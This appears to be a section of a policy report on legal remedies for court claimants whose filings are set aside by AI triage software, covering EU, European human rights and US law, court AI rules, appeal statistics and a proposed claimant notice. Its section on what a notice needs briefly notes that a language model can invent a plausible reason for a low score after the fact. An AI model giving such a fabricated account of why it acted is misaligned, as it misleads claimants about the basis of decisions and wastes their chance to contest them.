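When they do apply, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the court, as the user, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a risk to people's rights. The court must also tell people if the system makes or assists decisions about them. That would be the first general duty in Europe to tell claimants that software had sorted their claims.

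The court must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is too short for this purpose. If the court kept them only that long, an audit that samples a year's claims would find some records missing. A worker with two years to sue might still be in time after the court had deleted the only evidence of why nobody read the claim. Courts should keep the logs for as long as a claimant could contest the outcome.

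*Article 86* of the Act also gives a person the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. This article is not in the chapter that the EU postponed, so on paper it has applied since August 2026. A court could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules take effect. It could also reply that the right belongs to someone subject to a decision based on the software's output, and that it has made no such decision.

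### When a score is a decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, offers an answer to that second reply. Its Article 22 restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Verfassungsblog (2023) breaks this rule into three conditions: a decision, solely automated processing, and a serious effect. Where the law allows such decisions, it must provide safeguards, which normally include human review and a way to contest the result.

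A person known as OQ was refused a loan and wanted to know how SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that its scores fell outside Article 22 of the GDPR because it only supplied a number and the bank decided. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

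A court clerk who signs whatever the software recommends is in the same position as the bank that relied on SCHUFA's scores. An office that reads filings in order of score is arguably in that position too. In the earlier queue example, nobody ever read the filings that scored in the bottom fifth, so the scores were more closely tied to the result than SCHUFA's scores were to loans.

It is harder to tell how much a clerk relies on the software when the clerk does open the files. Most petitions fail anyway, so a clerk could often agree with the software without relying heavily on it. A court could test this by slipping in a few valid filings with low scores and checking whether the clerk lets them through or just signs off on the low score.

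Relying on this ruling has limits. It concerned a score of a person's creditworthiness, and a court might say that its software scores claims, not people, although Article 22 covers automated decisions in general. National law can also authorise automated decisions if it adds safeguards. Data protection authorities are not allowed to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a claimant would probably have to bring any challenge before the same judiciary that bought the software.

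The European Commission has also proposed weakening Article 22. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, a draft compromise among the member states did not include that proposal.

In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU court held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a copy of the algorithm would not be enough. The judges suggested that it might help to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. This would be more useful to a claimant than a score, because if she learns that the software found no date of dismissal, she can supply one.

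### The right to a court

The European Convention on Human Rights may protect a claimant whose claim nobody read better than either EU law, because the claimant does not have to show that a decision was made. In *Golder v. United Kingdom* (1975), the government refused to let a prisoner consult a solicitor about suing a guard. The European Court of Human Rights held that Article 6, the right to a fair trial, also includes a right to bring a civil claim before a court. States may limit that right with deadlines and fees, but the limits must be proportionate and must not destroy the essence of the right.

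Article 6 also requires a hearing within a reasonable time. A filing left at the bottom of a queue indefinitely fails that requirement, even if it was only ranked low and never formally rejected. If a judge rejects the claim, the article requires reasons. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), the Court found a violation because a Spanish appeal court had not answered a tenant's argument that the case against him was out of time. By that standard, a rejection based on a summary that omitted Teresa's retaliation claim would be open to challenge, since it would leave her main point unanswered.

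Getting there is difficult because a claimant has to exhaust the national courts first, and a single judge in Strasbourg may then reject the application in the standard four sentences.

### American law and the claim nobody reached

The closest American precedent also concerns inaction. Laverne Logan said an Illinois company had fired him because one of his legs was shorter than the other. He complained in time to the state's employment commission, which had 120 days to hold a conference. It mistakenly scheduled the conference five days too late, and the Illinois courts ruled that his claim had lapsed. In *Logan v. Zimmerman Brush Co.* (1982), the US Supreme Court reversed. It held that the right to pursue the claim was a form of property, and that the state could not take it away through its own procedure without hearing him.

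A court that lets a wage claim expire in an unread queue does much the same thing, except that Logan knew what had happened to him and his state had set itself a deadline by law.

The *Mathews v. Eldridge* balancing test then determines what process the court owes. In the invented court, when one claimant in ten asks for a reading, staff find 15 valid claims in 500 readings. At $10 a reading, each valid claim costs $333 to find, a little more than Charles Ray Johnson's $293 wage shortfall and far less than a lost job is worth to someone like Teresa. The test gives much less support to having a person read every filing before the software sets any aside. Eldridge lost because he could have a full hearing later, so a prompt reading on request may be all the Constitution requires.

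People also have a constitutional right of access to the courts, but it is hard to use here. In *Lewis v. Casey* (1996), a case about prison law libraries, the Supreme Court required prisoners to show that the failings they complained of had hindered a nonfrivolous claim. A person whose filing sits unread can't easily show that until somebody reads it. The Louisiana prisoners were in that position until Jerrold Peterson's papers reached them.

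### What courts have told their own staff

Several judiciaries have written AI rules for judges and staff, most of them since 2024. The US federal judiciary issued interim guidance in July 2025. In October, its administrative office told the Senate that the guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, and lets individual courts write their own policies. The same month, the D.C. Courts, which handle local cases in Washington, adopted a policy against delegating decisions to AI.

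California went further and made a rule that binds its courts. Under Rule 10.430, any court that allows generative AI had to adopt a policy by December 2025. The policy must forbid staff from entering confidential information into public tools and from using AI to discriminate unlawfully, and require them to check accuracy. But the rule covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text or images. A program that only gives each filing a number appears to fall outside it. So does a judge's own decision-making, which a separate, non-binding standard covers.

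Colombia's rule on judges' use of AI came out of a child's health case. A judge in Cartagena ordered an insurer to pay for an autistic boy's treatment and included answers from ChatGPT in his judgment. The case was one of the few that the Constitutional Court picked for review. In ruling T-323 of 2024, the court found no breach of due process because the judge had reached and reasoned his decision before he consulted the chatbot. It held that AI may support a judge but not replace human reasoning, and that judges must be open about using it and check what it produces. It also ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines, which followed that December.

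The ruling's test, whether a human had already decided, works well for drafting but gives no protection in triage, where the software acts before any judge has looked at the claim.

Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted the most detailed rules in Resolution 615 of March 2025. They sort court AI by risk, require human supervision, and classify as high-risk any software that draws conclusions about how the law applies to the facts. They also forbid ranking people to judge the plausibility of their rights. But classifying and grouping cases counts as low-risk if a person supervises it. VICTOR, the Supreme Court's tool for matching appeals to themes, would fall in the low-risk group, even though a wrong match can do harm.

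These rules sensibly address the danger that judges had in mind, a chatbot writing the judgment. They all tell people who work for the court how to behave, but none gives a claimant a procedure for finding out that software set the claim aside and having a person read it.

### Do people who are refused appeal?

A right to ask for a reading helps only those who use it. The best evidence on how many do comes from large benefit systems, especially American disability benefits, where a refused applicant can go through several levels of review.

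State agencies make the first decision from the file. A refused applicant has 60 days to ask for reconsideration by a different examiner and, if refused again, can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. In the years up to fiscal 2024, the last for which the pattern is well established, somewhat under 40% of claims were granted at first, about 15% at reconsideration and roughly half at a hearing, according to Social Security's figures. Judging by the number of cases at each level, about half of those refused at first go no further.

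At those rates, out of 100 applicants, the agency grants roughly 38 claims and refuses 62. Of those 62 people, 31 ask for reconsideration and about 5 win. If three-quarters of the remaining 26 go on to a hearing, about 20 appear before a judge and 10 win. So 15 of the 62, or about one in four, eventually get benefits. Another 37 give up before a judge hears their case.

A win on appeal does not prove that the first decision was wrong, because in the months between, people may get sicker, obtain new medical records or find a lawyer. Those who persist probably also have stronger cases than those who stop. But some of the 37 who stopped almost certainly had good cases too. If only one in five of them would have won, the system missed about seven more people who qualified.

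People appeal even less often under private Medicare plans. In 2023, according to the health research organisation KFF, insurers running these plans refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly overturned the refusal in 81.7% of those appeals.

The invented court's software discarded 100 valid claims. If half of the claimants ask for a human reading, as in the disability system, and the reader recognises four valid claims in five, the court recovers 40. If 11.7% ask, it recovers about nine. If the court doesn't notify them, it recovers none.

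Even the higher figure may be optimistic for a court. Disability applicants get a written refusal, the appeal is free, and lawyers take cases for a share of the back payments. A worker owed a few hundred dollars has no such lawyer, and a person told that a computer found no basis for the claim may believe it. A low number of appeals is therefore not evidence that the software is accurate, and a court should not publish it as such.

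Judging by the disability figures, the kind of review also seems to matter. A second examiner with the same file reverses about one refusal in seven, while a judge who meets the applicant reverses about half. Part of the gap arises because weaker cases drop out between the two reviews. The rest is to be expected, since the judge can ask the applicant questions.

### What a usable appeal needs

Suppose that the court's software has set Teresa's complaint aside. A notice that would be of use to her could read:

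> No person has read your complaint. Software put it in a group that staff do not normally read, because it looked like a discrimination claim and we found no earlier complaint to the EEOC. You can ask for a person to read it by ticking the box and returning this page by 1 June, or by phoning us. This is free and you do not need to give a reason. Your filing date is still 3 February.

**The notice says that software sorted the claim.** Without that sentence, Teresa would assume that someone at the court had considered her case and found it hopeless. The court also has to make sure the notice arrives and can be understood. People without lawyers may move after filing, and a letter in English is little use to someone who filed in Spanish. The court should send the notice by both letter and text message, in the language of the filing. When a letter comes back undelivered, staff should read the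 claim themselves, because that claimant cannot ask them to.

**The reason is specific.** Despite what she typed at the top, Teresa has never claimed race or age discrimination. When she reads that the court was looking for an EEOC complaint, she can see the mistake and say that she was fired for calling the Labor Department. She could not have learned that from "Insufficient legal basis." The reason must also be the one the software acted on. A language model can easily write a plausible explanation for a low score after the fact, and a claimant who answers an invented reason wastes her one chance. If the court has only a score, it should say so, and it should probably not use that software to set claims aside.

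Some court managers will worry that specific reasons teach people to beat the filter. Whether this is a problem depends on the reason. The court gets better complaints if people learn to give the date they were fired, but software that teaches them to avoid misspellings was measuring something that has no bearing on whether a claim is valid.

**Claimants should have time to correct a filing.** Sixty days, as in the disability system, is reasonable for someone who has to find a pay stub or an adviser. The period should start on the day the claimant receives the notice. A correction should add to the first filing, not replace it, or a person who sends one missing date might lose everything else in the complaint.

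**The legal deadline stops running.** Suppose Teresa, who normally has two years to sue, filed 20 months after she was fired and the court returned her complaint five months later. For deadlines, American courts generally treat a case dismissed without prejudice as if it had never been filed, so she would be too late to accept the invitation to file again unless she could prove a wilful violation and get a third year. If the deadline stops running while the court holds her complaint, she still has four months.

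Employers can fairly object to this, because a company might first hear of Teresa's claim years later, and time limits exist partly so that nobody has to defend a case after the records are gone. When the court sets a claim aside for more than a few months, it can send the employer a short notice to keep its records.

**A person reads the claim without seeing the software's verdict.** A reviewer who sees the same score, summary and recommendation as the first clerk will tend to repeat the mistake. The reviewer should get only the original filing and whatever the claimant has added, and the court should mix these filings with new ones so that the reviewer doesn't expect them to be bad. The review has to be free, because a fee would screen out people with small claims. The reviewer should be allowed to phone the claimant and ask one question.

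**The court reopens claims when an audit finds an error.** This covers people who never replied, and it is the only protection for someone who gave up. It needs its own rule because ordinary finality rules can prevent it. In US federal courts, a party normally has a year to ask for a judgment to be set aside for a mistake. Similar rules stopped states from correcting some of the improper denials that the unemployment audits found. The defendant's interest in finality is weaker than usual if the court never told them about the claim.

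Where the loss is severe and hard to reverse, as with an eviction or a prisoner's petition, a human reviewer should read the filing before anyone sends a notice, so that the claim does not depend on the claimant's reply.

### If everybody appeals

A free reading on request is affordable because few people ask for it, and those who ask are more likely to have a valid claim. A chatbot can tick the box, write the letter and track the deadline for everyone, which could increase the number of requests and make a request a weaker sign of a valid claim. The AI Act's rules for courts would not discourage this, since software that parties use to prepare their own papers is outside the high-risk class.

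The invented court's last 5,000 discarded filings, with their 30 valid claims, show how the sums change. Suppose that AI brings in almost all of the 30, along with more and more of the others:

| Share of claimants who ask | Filings read | Valid claims among them | Share that is valid | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 15 | 3.0% | 83 |
| 27% | 1,350 | 27 | 2.0% | 225 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 27 | 1.1% | 417 |
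| 100% | 5,000 | 30 | 0.6% | 833 |

By the 2% threshold used earlier, the right to a reading is worth the staff time until about 27% of claimants use it. Up to that point, AI helps by bringing in 12 people with valid claims who would otherwise have stayed silent. If 50% of claimants used the right, requests would take up 417 of the 500 hours that court staff have for all their reading.

That is a serious burden, but it is limited. If each filing carries a right to one reading, staff will at worst read everything once, as they would have to without the software. Sending a longer letter doesn't entitle anyone to a second reading. For the few who would keep filing just to use the box, an order to get permission before filing remains the right tool.

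If half of claimants ask for a person to read their filing, a court would do better to shorten each reading than to charge a fee or demand a reasoned appeal, which would favour whoever has the best chatbot. If software lists the events in a complaint with their page numbers, without a score or recommendation, a clerk might check a short filing in two minutes instead of ten. The share of valid claims needed to justify reading then falls from 2% to 0.4%. Even if the quicker reader recognises only 70% of valid claims, that threshold rises no higher than about 0.6%, which is the share of valid claims among all 5,000 filings. The court could then just about justify reading every filing without waiting for anyone to ask.
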